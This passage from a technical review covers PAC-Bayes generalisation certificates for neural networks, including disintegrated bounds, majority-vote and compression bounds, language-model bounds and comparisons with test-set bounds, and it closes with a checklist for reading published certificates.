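The Rényi bound gave the lowest average certificate in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset, learning rate and variance. The log-ratio bound failed at the higher learning rate, where its penalty on CIFAR-10 reached about 8,700 nats, against 3 nats for the Rényi divergence. It failed because training had moved the means too far, which Viallard and colleagues attribute to the noise in the objective. An unlucky final draw does not explain the failure, because the spread of the log ratio across the 400 draws was only about 130 nats, as the formula predicts.

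The table shows tighter certificates for one network than for the average of many, even though the Rényi penalty is twice the KL term. Viallard and colleagues explain that the stochastic certificate has to allow for estimating the training error from a sample, and they sampled only 400 networks. On CIFAR-10, this allowance alone raises the upper limit on the training error from about 28 to 35 per cent. With the 150,000 samples that Dziugaite and Roy used, the stochastic certificate would be about 30.1 per cent, almost the same as the 30.2 for one draw. The main advantage of certifying one network is that it needs less computation, because one pass over the training data gives its error exactly.

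In the rows with the low learning rate, the posterior had hardly moved from the prior. On MNIST the Rényi divergence was 0.0007 nats, so the 1.3 per cent bound is effectively a test-set bound. An ordinary test-set bound on the best of ten saved networks with the same training error would be about 1.1 per cent. The test error was 0.8 per cent.

The journal version, *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2024), varies the share of data given to the prior from 0 to 90 per cent. An even split worked well at the low learning rate. At the higher one, the log-ratio bounds got worse as the prior's share grew, because a large penalty was divided by fewer remaining examples. The journal version also clears up which network the theorem covers. One passage of the 2021 text gives the certified network weights w, which would make it the mean, whereas the 2024 text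 gives it weights w + ε.

### Gradient descent as the random draw

Most practitioners never draw weights from a posterior, but they do draw the initial weights at random. In *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2025) use the initialization as the only source of randomness. The prior is the distribution of the initial weights, and the posterior is the distribution of the weights after gradient descent on the given data. The trained network is a draw from this posterior, so a disintegrated bound applies to it without added noise.

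To compute the log ratio, one has to know how densely the trained weights are spread, and this follows from the path that training took. A step of size η multiplies a small volume of weights by the determinant of I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the steps are small enough that two starting points never merge, then

ln(Q(h)/P(h)) = ln P(w₀) − ln P(w_T) − Σₖ ln |det(I − ηHₖ)|

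with w₀ the initial and w_T the trained weights. The first two terms measure how much less probable the trained weights are under the prior than the initial ones. The sum measures how strongly training has squeezed the cloud of possible starting points. Squeezing one direction to a tenth of its width adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so doing this in 10,000 directions would add 23,000 nats.

This guarantee is the closest to what practitioners do, since it covers the network that ordinary training returns. But gradient descent does nothing to keep the penalty small, whereas training on a bound leaves weights noisy wherever more precision would raise the bound. The calculation also needs the curvature at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

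### Majority votes that use disagreement

The vote errs at most twice as often as the stochastic network, which turns the 31.6 per cent certificate of the opening experiment into 63.2 per cent for a vote with a test error of 5.7 per cent. The factor of two ignores how the voters' mistakes overlap. Let e be the share of voters that get a particular example wrong. The vote can fail only where e is at least ½, and the average of e is the stochastic error. Consider two cases where that average is 30 per cent:

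| Case | Vote's error | Factor two | Second-order bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every example fools 30% of the voters | 0% | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| 30% of examples fool all the voters | 30% | 60% | 120% | 84% |

The *second-order bound* is four times the average of e², which is the probability that two randomly drawn voters both err. The *C-bound*, for two classes, also uses the variance of e:

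R(vote) ≤ Var(e) / [ Var(e) + (½ − average e)² ]

*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) ranks the factor-two bound, the second-order bound and the C-bound by tightness. If two random voters disagree at least as often as one random voter errs, the C-bound is the tightest and the factor-two bound the loosest. Otherwise, the factor-two bound is the tightest, followed by the C-bound and then the second-order bound.

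A certificate needs an upper bound on the joint error of two voters, and drawing two voters doubles the KL term. In the opening experiment, the KL term rises from about 8,300 nats to 16,600, or 0.28 per training image, so the second-order bound would be 97 per cent even if no two voters ever erred together on the training data. With a learned prior the KL term is tiny, but the sampled networks probably agree on nearly every image, and in that case the factor-two bound is the better choice.

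The *binomial bound* on the majority vote's error is twice the probability that at least half of N randomly drawn voters err. It gets closer to the vote's error as N grows, but the KL term is multiplied by N. Likewise, the KL term is multiplied by 100 if one fixes 100 sampled networks and certifies their vote by treating them as a single random draw of 100 networks. For the fully connected MNIST network with a learned prior, whose KL term is about 30 nats, the penalty would be 3,000 nats and the certificate about 15 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent from the factor-two bound.

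### Drawing a whole vote

Zantedeschi and co-authors avoided these indirect steps in 2021 by drawing the voting weights at random instead of drawing a single voter. They fix a set of voters and learn a distribution over lists of voting weights. Each draw is a complete weighted vote, so the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average error of these votes directly. The predictor is still stochastic, because it draws new voting weights for every input.

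Bastian and colleagues draw a single set of voting weights, keep it fixed and apply the disintegrated bounds to the resulting vote. They compared this with older methods on 15 datasets, using one-threshold rules as voters for two-class problems and the trees of random forests for the others. On MNIST, the certificate was 16.0 per cent with the log ratio and 16.6 per cent with the Rényi divergence. It was 15.9 per cent for the stochastic vote, and 30.8 (binomial), 44.8 (second-order) and 47.2 per cent (factor two) for the methods that go through a surrogate. The log ratio was consistently tighter than the Rényi divergence here, unlike in the neural network experiments. The posterior covers only a few hundred voting weights instead of all the weights of a network, so there is much less noise to disrupt training.

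For problems with more than two classes, the certificate bounds only the average risk of two majority votes. Bastian and colleagues split the data in half, grow trees on each half and learn voting weights for them on the other half, which produces the two votes. The certified bound on the average is 16.0 per cent, so either vote alone is certified only up to twice that, 32 per cent. Picking between the votes at random for each input keeps the 16.0 per cent bound but makes the predictor stochastic again.

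A poor vote can also have a tight certificate. On Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, the drawn votes had a certificate of 26.8 per cent and a test error of 24.07 per cent in all ten runs. About 24 per cent of the people in the dataset earn that much, so these votes had probably learned to answer "no" every time. The vote trained on the binomial bound had a certificate of 41.0 per cent but a test error of 16.2 per cent.

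### An exact relation, and what it costs to use

Leblanc and Germain start from the identity in the previous section, R(h) = (R(Q) − b) / (a − b), where a and b are the stochastic predictor's error rates on the examples that h gets wrong and right. It holds whenever a and b differ, but nobody can observe either rate on new data. Using it for a predictor chosen after training requires lower limits on a and b that hold with certainty for every candidate, and the limit for a must be above the limit for b.

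Votes provide such limits. The usual one is a ≥ ½, which Leblanc and Germain noticed is often too cautious. A vote can fail only if voters with at least half of the weight are wrong. If three voters have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the smallest such total is 0.3 + 0.3, so a is at least 0.6. With b at zero, the vote's risk is then at most R(Q)/0.6, or about 1.67 times R(Q) instead of twice R(Q).

Finding the smallest total for 200 voters means splitting their weights into two groups that are as equal as possible. This is the *partition problem*, which is NP-complete, but existing software can handle it at this size. Leblanc and Germain extend the argument to Gaussian distributions over the voting weights and to Dirichlet distributions, which produce positive weights. Here the certified vote uses the distribution's parameters as its weights, so it is the counterpart of the posterior-mean network.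 They list neural networks among their suggestions for future work.

They first minimise a bound on the stochastic risk. Then they make the weights harder to split evenly by setting the smallest to zero and shifting weight from the small ones to the large ones. The table shows six of their twelve datasets. The last column gives the lowest test error among all the methods they compared.

| Dataset | Factor two: bound | Factor two: test error | Partition: bound | Partition: test error | Best test error |
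|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Adult | 46.9% | 22.2% | 23.2% | 21.7% | 15.8% |
| CodRNA | 40.2% | 12.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Pendigits | 12.0% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7% | 17.1% | 26.6% | 25.4% | 13.0% |
| MNIST | 26.9% | 8.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 4.3% |

The partition bound was at least as good as every competitor on all twelve datasets. Leblanc and Germain describe the gain as up to a factor of two, though on Sensorless the bound fell from 15.3 to 1.4 per cent.

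On Mushrooms the improvement is exactly a factor of two and the test error is unchanged. Two more datasets show the same pattern. This happens if a single voter holds nearly all the weight, because then a is 1, the factor of two disappears, and the predictor is just that voter. Uneven weights tighten the partition bound, but they can also reduce the benefit of voting, which comes from many voters' mistakes cancelling out.

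The loss of accuracy is clearest on MNIST, where the guarantee improves by 3.3 points but the test error nearly triples, from 8.0 to 22.6 per cent. Leblanc and Germain report whichever distribution gave the lowest bound. On MNIST, the Dirichlet distribution would have given a bound of 31.3 per cent and a test error of 4.3 per cent. They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and a representative certificate. For a user who cares about mistakes, the Dirichlet vote is better, even though its guarantee is weaker.

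### Networks with the randomness averaged out

For some architectures one can calculate the average prediction of all sampled networks. Letarte and co-authors did so in *Dichotomize and Generalize* (2019) for two-class networks whose units output only +1 or −1. As in the previous section, the average output of such a unit under Gaussian noise is an erf function, here erf(w · x / (√2 ‖x‖)) for mean weights w, input x and noise of variance 1. A hidden layer of d such units can produce 2^d patterns of signs, and since the units are independent, the probability of each pattern s is a product of d factors. The average output of a network with one hidden layer is therefore

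F(x) = Σₛ (probability of s given x) · erf( w₂ · s / √(2d) )

with w₂ the mean weights of the output unit. This is a deterministic function between −1 and +1. The sum has 1,024 terms for ten hidden units and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so wide layers again require sampling.

The certificate covers F only under the *linear loss* ½(1 − yF(x)), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. That loss is the probability that a randomly drawn binary network misclassifies x, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for the stochastic network also bounds the expected linear loss of F. The predicted label is the sign of F(x), which is the majority vote of the binary networks, and its error rate is guaranteed only to be at most twice the bound. The bound does not cover the network with every weight set to its mean, which is a different predictor.

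Biggs and Guedj average over only the last layer in *Differentiable PAC-Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks* (2021). They draw random weights for the earlier layers and apply the erf formula to the output unit. This *partial aggregation* makes the gradients less noisy and allows networks that output a sign to be trained on the error rate without a surrogate loss. The earlier layers stay random, so the certificate applies to the stochastic network, or equivalently to the linear loss of its average output. The Gaussian-output methods of Clerico and co-authors make training easier for a similar reason and also certify only the stochastic network.

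## Bounds that avoid paying for every weight: compression and later proposals

A PAC-Bayes bound can cover a single deterministic network directly if the prior is discrete. With a continuous prior, the KL term for a single network is infinite. A prior over a countable list of networks gives each network h a positive probability P(h), and the KL term for choosing h is ln(1/P(h)). This term depends only on the prior probability of h, so it no longer adds up a contribution from each weight.

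### Turning a code length into a certificate

The usual way to build such a prior is to fix a code that writes each network on the list as a string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the prior can give a network with an ℓ-bit string probability 2^(−ℓ), since these probabilities add up to at most 1. The KL term is then ℓ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. If the strings don't mark their own end, stating the length adds about 2 ln ℓ nats. Like any prior, the code must not depend on the training data, but once it is fixed, a practitioner can compress a network in many ways and keep the version with the lowest certificate.

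Suppose that a network has a code of 3,000 bits and misclassifies 4 per cent of 60,000 training images, and that δ is 0.05. Then

KL = 3,000 × 0.693 + 2 ln 3,000 ≈ 2,095 nats

K = (2,095 + ln(2√60,000 / 0.05)) / 60,000 ≈ 0.035

Inverting the small-kl bound gives a certificate of 11.4 per cent. With no training errors it would be 3.4 per cent.

Ordinary storage of a LeNet-5 with 431,000 weights takes 32 bits per weight, or 13.8 million bits in total. That is about 159 nats per training image, which makes the certificate vacuous. A useful certificate needs a code thousands of times shorter.

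### Pruned networks on ImageNet

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this argument to ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They began with SqueezeNet, a small network that its designers had already compressed to 0.47 megabytes. Using the code length alone, they certified an error of at most 98.6 per cent for a deterministic network, slightly below the 99.9 per cent error of random guessing.

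To get a better result, they compressed a MobileNet themselves. They removed 67 per cent of its weights, restricted the remaining weights in each layer to a short list of values, and stored the positions and values in 452 kilobytes. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which saved bits as it had for Hinton and van Camp. This reduced the effective size by 102 kilobytes to 350, and training accuracy fell from 67 to 65 per cent.

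The resulting certificate was 96.5 per cent for the error and 89 per cent for the chance that the correct class is missing from the network's five best guesses. Without noise, a compressed size of 452 kilobytes and a training error of 33 per cent would give a certificate of about 98 per cent. The noise therefore lowered the certificate by about 1.5 points, but it also made the certified network stochastic again.

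Zhou and colleagues also worked out how much compression a useful bound would need. If a network with 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, the bound on its error would be about 32 per cent.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning is wasteful because the code has to record which weights remain. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead train only a short list of numbers w and compute all the weights from it:

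weights = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ holds the random initial weights and P is a large random matrix. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate both, so the code only has to describe w. Each number in w takes one of L values, which training also adjusts, and frequent values get shorter codes. If w has d numbers and H is the average information per number in bits, the code length is at most

dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

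with dH and log₂ d rounded up. For MNIST the best choice was d = 1,000 and L = 7. If the seven values are equally common, H is 2.81 and the formula gives 2,992 bits, or 0.37 kilobytes. Lotfi and colleagues report 0.38. Searching over d, L and two training settings adds less than 10 bits.

The table shows their certificates with a random start and with θ₀ taken from a network that had already learned another dataset.

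| Dataset | d, random start | Code length | Certificate | Pretrained on | Certificate, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | SVHN (house numbers) | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | CIFAR-10 | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | ImageNet | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | ImageNet | 81.3% |

On ImageNet the code took 46.3 kilobytes and the certificate was 93.5 per cent (94.1 in their text). When they replaced the subspace with pruning on CIFAR-10, the code grew to 57.8 kilobytes and the certificate rose to 100 per cent. In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues reported data-free CIFAR-10 certificates of around 75 per cent for networks with Gaussian noise.

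#### What compression costs

These certificates cover the compressed networks. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can bound the error of the original network through its compressed version. The certificate is therefore useful in practice only if one deploys the compressed network, which is much less accurate than the original.

The published code size of 1.2 kilobytes and certificate of 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 imply that the compressed network misclassified about 32 per cent of its training images, whereas ordinary networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The corresponding figure on ImageNet is nearly three quarters. More than half of each certificate is therefore training error that remained after compression.

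Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, object to the claim that such bounds explain generalisation. They argue that a bound with a large training error of this kind mostly measures the quality of the compression scheme. They also found that the KL term stays almost flat as the training set grows. A flat KL term doesn't harm a certificate, because the bound divides it by n, but it means that the code length hardly reflects how the learning problem changes with more data.

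Bounds based on code length are also tighter for small networks, although larger ones usually generalise better. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a certificate of 74.7 per cent, against 58.2 for the small convolutional network in the table. Lotfi and colleagues found that larger networks compress by a larger factor but still have slightly longer codes.

The method does separate real labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain 50,000 × log₂ 10 bits, about 20 kilobytes, and by a counting argument almost no such labelling has a noticeably shorter description. A network that reproduces the labels perfectly is a description of them, so its code can't be much shorter either. K is therefore at least about ln 10 per image, and with zero training error the certificate is at least about 1 − e^(−ln 10), or 90 per cent, which is the error the network would have on new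 data.

#### A pretrained start as a learned prior

When training starts from a pretrained network, the code describes only how the final network differs from it. The prior therefore favours networks near weights that are already useful, as a learned prior does. But the pretraining used a different dataset, so all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images remain available for the certificate.

On CIFAR-10, starting from a pretrained network shortened the code from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes. Most of the gain came from the implied training error, which fell from about 32 to about 14 per cent. This fits the theorem of Picard-Weibel and colleagues that the best certificate depends on how much prior probability accurate networks have.

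Lotfi and colleagues also trained θ₀ on part of the target dataset, which lowered the CIFAR-10 certificate to 16.6 per cent and the ImageNet certificate to 40.9 per cent. The best value of d was then zero, so the network learned nothing from the rest of the data, and the certificate became a test-set bound on the network trained on the first part.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy. To put an upper limit on this loss, the bounds for language models use a smoothed model, which mixes the original prediction with a uniform guess over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

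smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

In bits, the loss is now at most log₂(V/α). With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.01 that is about 22. The bound adds to the training loss

Δ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ]

where Δ is the range of the loss and m the number of data points.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) counts each document as one data point, so m is fairly small and the code has to be very short. Its compression method, SubLoRA, changes each weight matrix only by adding a product of two thin matrices, and trains their entries in a random subspace.

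| | SubLoRA | Original model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Loss on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |

The certificate is non-vacuous, but the model it covers predicts text badly. A loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20 for the correct token, and a loss of 10.53 bits to about 1 in 1,500. The original model's certificate is far above the loss of random guessing.

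*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, m is 1,000 times larger, so a code can be about 1,000 times longer for the same penalty and the model needs much less compression. The proof cannot treat tokens as independent draws, because tokens in a document depend on one another. Both papers bound an average smoothed loss, which does not directly measure how often the model gives a false answer.

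### A prior over datasets

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, proposes to put the prior on data instead of weights. A Dirichlet process generates random probability distributions. Drawing a distribution over labelled images from it and training a network on that distribution gives a random network. The prior comes from the Dirichlet process before it is updated on the training set, and the posterior comes from the same process after the update. In practice, drawing from the posterior means retraining the network on randomly reweighted training images. The certificate thus nominally covers a stochastic predictor.

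The paper reports certificates for four networks on MNIST, with between 110,000 and 4.2 million weights. The certificates were 8.8 to 9.4 per cent for the three convolutional networks and 10.1 per cent for the fully connected one. The penalty was 8.70 points for all four, regardless of size. The paper also gives rates at which the bound shrinks with n for data near a low-dimensional surface.

The proof has a gap that undermines both. Processing two distributions in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the paper correctly concludes that the KL term between the two distributions of networks is at most the one between the two distributions of datasets. But it then divides the space of examples into 256 cells and computes the KL divergence from the number of examples in each. This counting is also a form of processing, so it gives a lower limit on the divergence between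 datasets, whereas the bound needs an upper limit. With the paper's continuous base distribution, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior gives positive weight to the exact training images and the prior gives them none.

With a single cell, the computed KL term is zero and the penalty on MNIST is about 0.9 percentage points for any network. A network that had memorised random labels would get a certified error of 0.9 per cent but be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the reported certificates guarantee nothing.

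The paper's comparison with earlier work is also misleading. It describes bounds with learned priors as vacuous for networks with a million weights or more, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified an error of at most 16.7 per cent for a network with 13 million weights.

### Certifying the original network through its representation

A certificate for one network can be carried over to another if the two usually agree. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the substitute also makes one or the two networks give different answers, so

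error of original ≤ error of substitute + rate of disagreement

Measuring disagreement requires fresh images but no labels. In 2026, Bazinet and co-authors used this idea with a separately trained substitute to certify an error of at most 17.4 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use it twice. They split the training data into five parts and train an extra network on each combination of four. The last hidden layer of such a network turns every image into a list of numbers, its *representation*. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar representations. The certificate adds upper limits on three rates:

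- the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the part left out of training;
- its disagreement with the extra network on the same part;
- the disagreement between the extra network and the final network, trained on all the data, on 10,000 unlabelled images.

The bound contains no KL term, weight norm or code length. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, which sum to 8.7 per cent. The theorem's allowances for sampling raise this to about 11.7 per cent, and the published bound, averaged over three runs, is 12.4 per cent. The network's test error was 4.3 per cent.

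| Method | Certified network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, random start | Compressed | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, learned prior | Trained on 50 or 80 per cent of the data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 44.4% |
| Bazinet and co-authors | Original | – | 17.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues | Original | 2.6% | 12.4% | 44.6% |

Göring and colleagues also certify an error of at most 23.1 per cent on ImageNet, but for a different kind of predictor. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the representation from DINOv2, an existing image model with 304 million weights. They train no network, and the 23.1 per cent is a test-set bound computed on about 10,000 labelled images.

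The nearest-neighbour step isn't needed for the guarantee on the original network, and it makes the certificate looser. The part left out has labels and the extra network never trained on it, so one can measure that network's error rate there directly. This rate is never larger than the first two rates combined. If the extra network erred on 5 per cent of those images, the CIFAR-10 certificate would be about 8 per cent. The nearest-neighbour step is useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether the representation or the final layer is at fault. In a ResNet-18 with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on its weights, accuracy fell to 67 per cent, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same noisy representation still reached 84 per cent. This suggests that much of the damage from weight noise happens in the final layer.

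The final network can train on every labelled image, which an ordinary held-out test does not allow. But the method requires extra training runs and fresh unlabelled images, which in these experiments were the standard test set. Using their labels would give a test-set bound of about 4.7 per cent on the error of the same ResNet-50.

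## Choosing a predictor and checking a reported certificate

After training, a practitioner has to choose which of five predictors to deploy. They differ in their guarantees, their accuracy and the computing resources they need to run.

| Predictor | Guarantee from the training data | Accuracy to expect | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic network | The PAC-Bayes certificate itself | Clearly worse than the mean network with a data-free prior, about equal with a learned one | One pass, with a new random number for every weight; two stored numbers per weight |
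| One sampled network | Almost the same certificate | On average the same as the stochastic network | One pass; one stored number per weight |
| Posterior-mean network | None of practical use for deep networks | Usually better than the stochastic network | One pass; one stored number per weight |
| Majority vote | Twice the stochastic network's certificate, sometimes less | Close to the mean network | One pass per voter, often 100 |
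| Compressed network | A certificate based on its code length | Often much worse than the uncompressed network | One pass; a very small file, which may unpack to full size |

A test-set bound works for all five. It only requires labelled examples that played no part in training or choosing the predictor.

### The trouble with random answers

The stochastic network has the most direct guarantee, but it can return different answers for the same input. Leblanc and Germain give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must receive one consistent result and random variation would erode trust and violate medical protocols. If 70 per cent of the sampled networks classify a scan as benign and 30 per cent as malignant, two independent readings of it disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent.

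A hospital could make the readings repeatable by computing the random numbers from the image file, so that the same file always gets the same weights. But a second scan taken a minute later would be a different file and get different weights, so the patient could still get two diagnoses. Drawing one network and keeping it avoids this problem with little change to the guarantee, but that network's weights are still noisy.

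### Testing the mean network on unused images

The mean network in the opening experiment, which had a data-free prior, misclassified 558 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. The certificate for the stochastic network holds with 96.5 per cent confidence, so a fair comparison sets δ to 0.035. The simplest formula is the *Chernoff test-set bound*:

kl(r ‖ R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

Here r is the test error rate and m is the number of test examples. The right side is 3.35/10,000, or 0.000335, and the largest R that satisfies the inequality is 6.2 per cent. The exact binomial calculation gives 6.0 per cent. The certificate for the stochastic network is 31.6 per cent.

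If a test set is available, there is also little reason to train on a PAC-Bayes bound. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave an error of 1.5 per cent, which the Chernoff formula turns into a guarantee of 1.9 per cent, though Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set aside another 2,400 training images to choose that network's settings.

#### What it costs in data

The 10,000 test images are a seventh of MNIST. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 per cent of their data for testing. At moderate error rates, the gap between the measured error and the bound shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many test examples. With 1,000 test images and the same error rate, the bound on the mean network would be 7.7 per cent. With 100 images and six mistakes, it would be about 14 per cent, still less than half the certificate for the stochastic network.

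#### What would spoil it

The bound fails if anyone uses the test images to build or choose the network. This includes stopping training when the test error is lowest, and comparing the test errors of the mean network and the majority vote to decide which to deploy.

If a network is chosen by its test error, a union bound can account for the choice by adding ln C to the numerator of the test-set bound, where C is the number of candidates. Picking the best of 600 networks this way would raise the bound from 6.2 to about 6.7 per cent if the winner had 558 mistakes. Picking by certificate adds no such term. A union bound cannot account for the decades in which researchers have chosen architectures by their results on the same 10,000 test images.

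Retraining on all 70,000 images after the test gives a new network, which the bound does not cover. A change in the source of the data also invalidates both kinds of guarantee. For example, Lamb and colleagues certify language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe, and they note that changing the judged model's system prompt requires recomputing the certificate.

### Guarantees from a few dozen examples

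Holding out data hurts most when data is scarce, so PAC-Bayes bounds should have an advantage on small datasets. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues tested this on datasets of about 30 to 60 examples in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021).

They first proved that no bound in the convex-function family described earlier, which includes Maurer's, can be lower than Maurer's bound with the ln(2√n) term removed. This term matters with 30 examples but hardly matters with 55,000.

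Suppose the posterior equals the prior, so the KL term is zero, and the stochastic network has an error rate of 1 in 30 on 30 examples. At 90 per cent confidence, Maurer's bound is 23.1 per cent. The lowest value any bound in the family can reach is 15.3 per cent, the same as the Chernoff test-set bound. For a single fixed network with one mistake on 30 examples, the binomial test-set bound is 12.4 per cent. Even the best bound in the family is therefore looser than the binomial bound here, and it can only make up the difference if the posterior improves on the prior.

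#### An experiment designed to favour the bounds

Foong and colleagues then measured how tight the bounds can get when everything is optimised for them. They generated 80,000 tasks, each of which was to sort points on a line into two classes, with boundaries set by a random smooth curve. They used these tasks to train a neural network that takes in a small dataset and returns a prior and a posterior, minimising the average PAC-Bayes bound. They trained a second network to produce classifiers with a low error on held-out points, for use with the test-set bounds. They varied the share of data used for the prior or for training from 0 to 80 per cent, and evaluated both networks on 1,024 new tasks, with the bounds at 90 per cent confidence.

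The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40 per cent of the data for the prior and were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial test-set bound was tighter still, with 40 per cent of the data for training and 60 per cent for testing, but the classifiers trained at that split had roughly twice the actual risk of the PAC-Bayes classifiers. The tasks had one-dimensional inputs and all the distributions were Gaussian, so the result may not hold for realistic data.

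#### A conflicting result on real data

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They compared two procedures on four real datasets after randomly deleting up to 98 per cent of the examples. The first held out 10 per cent of the remaining examples, trained an ordinary network on the rest and computed a test-set bound. The second trained a stochastic network with a learned prior on all the remaining examples and computed a PAC-Bayes certificate.

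On the smallest versions of Spambase (92 examples) and Bioresponse (75 examples), the test-set bounds were between 70 and 80 per cent, while the certificates were below 20 per cent for Spambase and below 50 per cent for Bioresponse. The other two datasets, which still had more than 200 examples after the deletions, showed no such difference.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with those of Foong and colleagues because the datasets and training methods differ. The size of the test set probably matters at least as much. A tenth of 92 examples is only nine, and a network that gets all nine right still has a test-set bound of 31 per cent. The certificates used 20 to 50 per cent of the data, or 18 to 46 examples. A fairer comparison would use a test-set bound on the learned prior's mean network, computed on those same examples. With 46 examples and no mistakes, that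 bound would be 7 per cent. However, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported similar results when they held out 20 per cent.

### When a certificate without held-out data is worth having

Lamb and colleagues varied the held-out share more finely, from 0.1 to 50 per cent. They adapted an existing judge by training a few extra numbers, rounded so coarsely that the change can take as few as 80 bits to write down. The code-length certificate covers the deployed deterministic model.

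Their certificates were tighter than the test-set bounds when only a small share of the data was held out, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida, which has 792 training examples. The test-set bounds became tighter once about 10 per cent was held out on Egida and on a second small dataset with 1,344 examples, and once about 1 per cent was held out on a dataset with 28,984. These shares are roughly 80 to 290 examples. On the largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, the two bounds stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

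The short code also reduces accuracy. With the smallest judge on Egida, the compact adaptation had a test error of 16.8 per cent and a certificate of 36.7 per cent. An ordinary adaptation of the same judge had an error of 8.7 per cent, but its certificate was vacuous. If one held out 79 examples, trained the ordinary adaptation on the rest and found seven mistakes on the held-out examples, the Chernoff bound would be about 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The judge would then be more accurate than the compact one and have a tighter guarantee, provided that losing a tenth of the training data did little harm.

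A certificate computed on the training data is therefore most useful when one cannot spare even 80 or so labelled examples. It can also help in choosing between models. Lamb and colleagues selected among nine versions of one judge, either by certificate or by error on a 10 per cent validation split. Selecting by certificate gave tighter guarantees on all four datasets but slightly higher average test error (21.7 per cent against 20.9).

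### A checklist for published certificates

These questions catch most misreadings of a published certificate:

1. Which predictor does it cover? A certificate for a network with a Gaussian posterior normally covers the stochastic network, and one based on compression covers the compressed network.
2. Which loss does it limit? A limit of 20 per cent on a rescaled cross-entropy can go with a much higher limit on the error rate.
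3. Did the authors learn the prior, and on how much data? If they did, n must count only the remaining examples. The figure to beat is then the test-set bound on the prior's mean network, which was lower than the certificate in 13 of 14 published cases.
4. Did they pay for tuning? The charge is negligible with tens of thousands of examples, but with 46 examples even four settings add 0.03 to the right side of the bound.
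5. How did they handle sampling error? For a stochastic network, look for the number of sampled networks and for δ′.
6. Does the accuracy printed beside the certificate belong to the same predictor?

The table applies these questions to the MNIST results in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz et al.) for the fully connected network trained with the quadratic objective.

| Question | Data-free prior | Learned prior |
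|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Stochastic network | Stochastic network |
| Loss | 31.6% for the error rate, 20.3% for the rescaled cross-entropy | 2.8% for the error rate, 1.5% for the rescaled cross-entropy |
| Data | None for the prior, 60,000 images for the certificate | 30,000 images for the prior, 30,000 for the certificate |
| Tuning | Up to 42 settings, not charged; less than 0.01 points | Up to 1,260 settings, not charged; about 0.1 points |
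| Sampling error | 150,000 draws, δ′ = 0.01 | 150,000 draws, δ′ = 0.01 |
| Test error: stochastic, mean, vote | 9.2%, 5.6%, 5.7% | 2.0%, 1.9%, 1.9% |

With the data-free prior, comparing the cross-entropy certificate of 20.3 per cent with the mean network's 5.6 per cent would make the bound look much tighter than it is, because the two figures are for different losses and different predictors.

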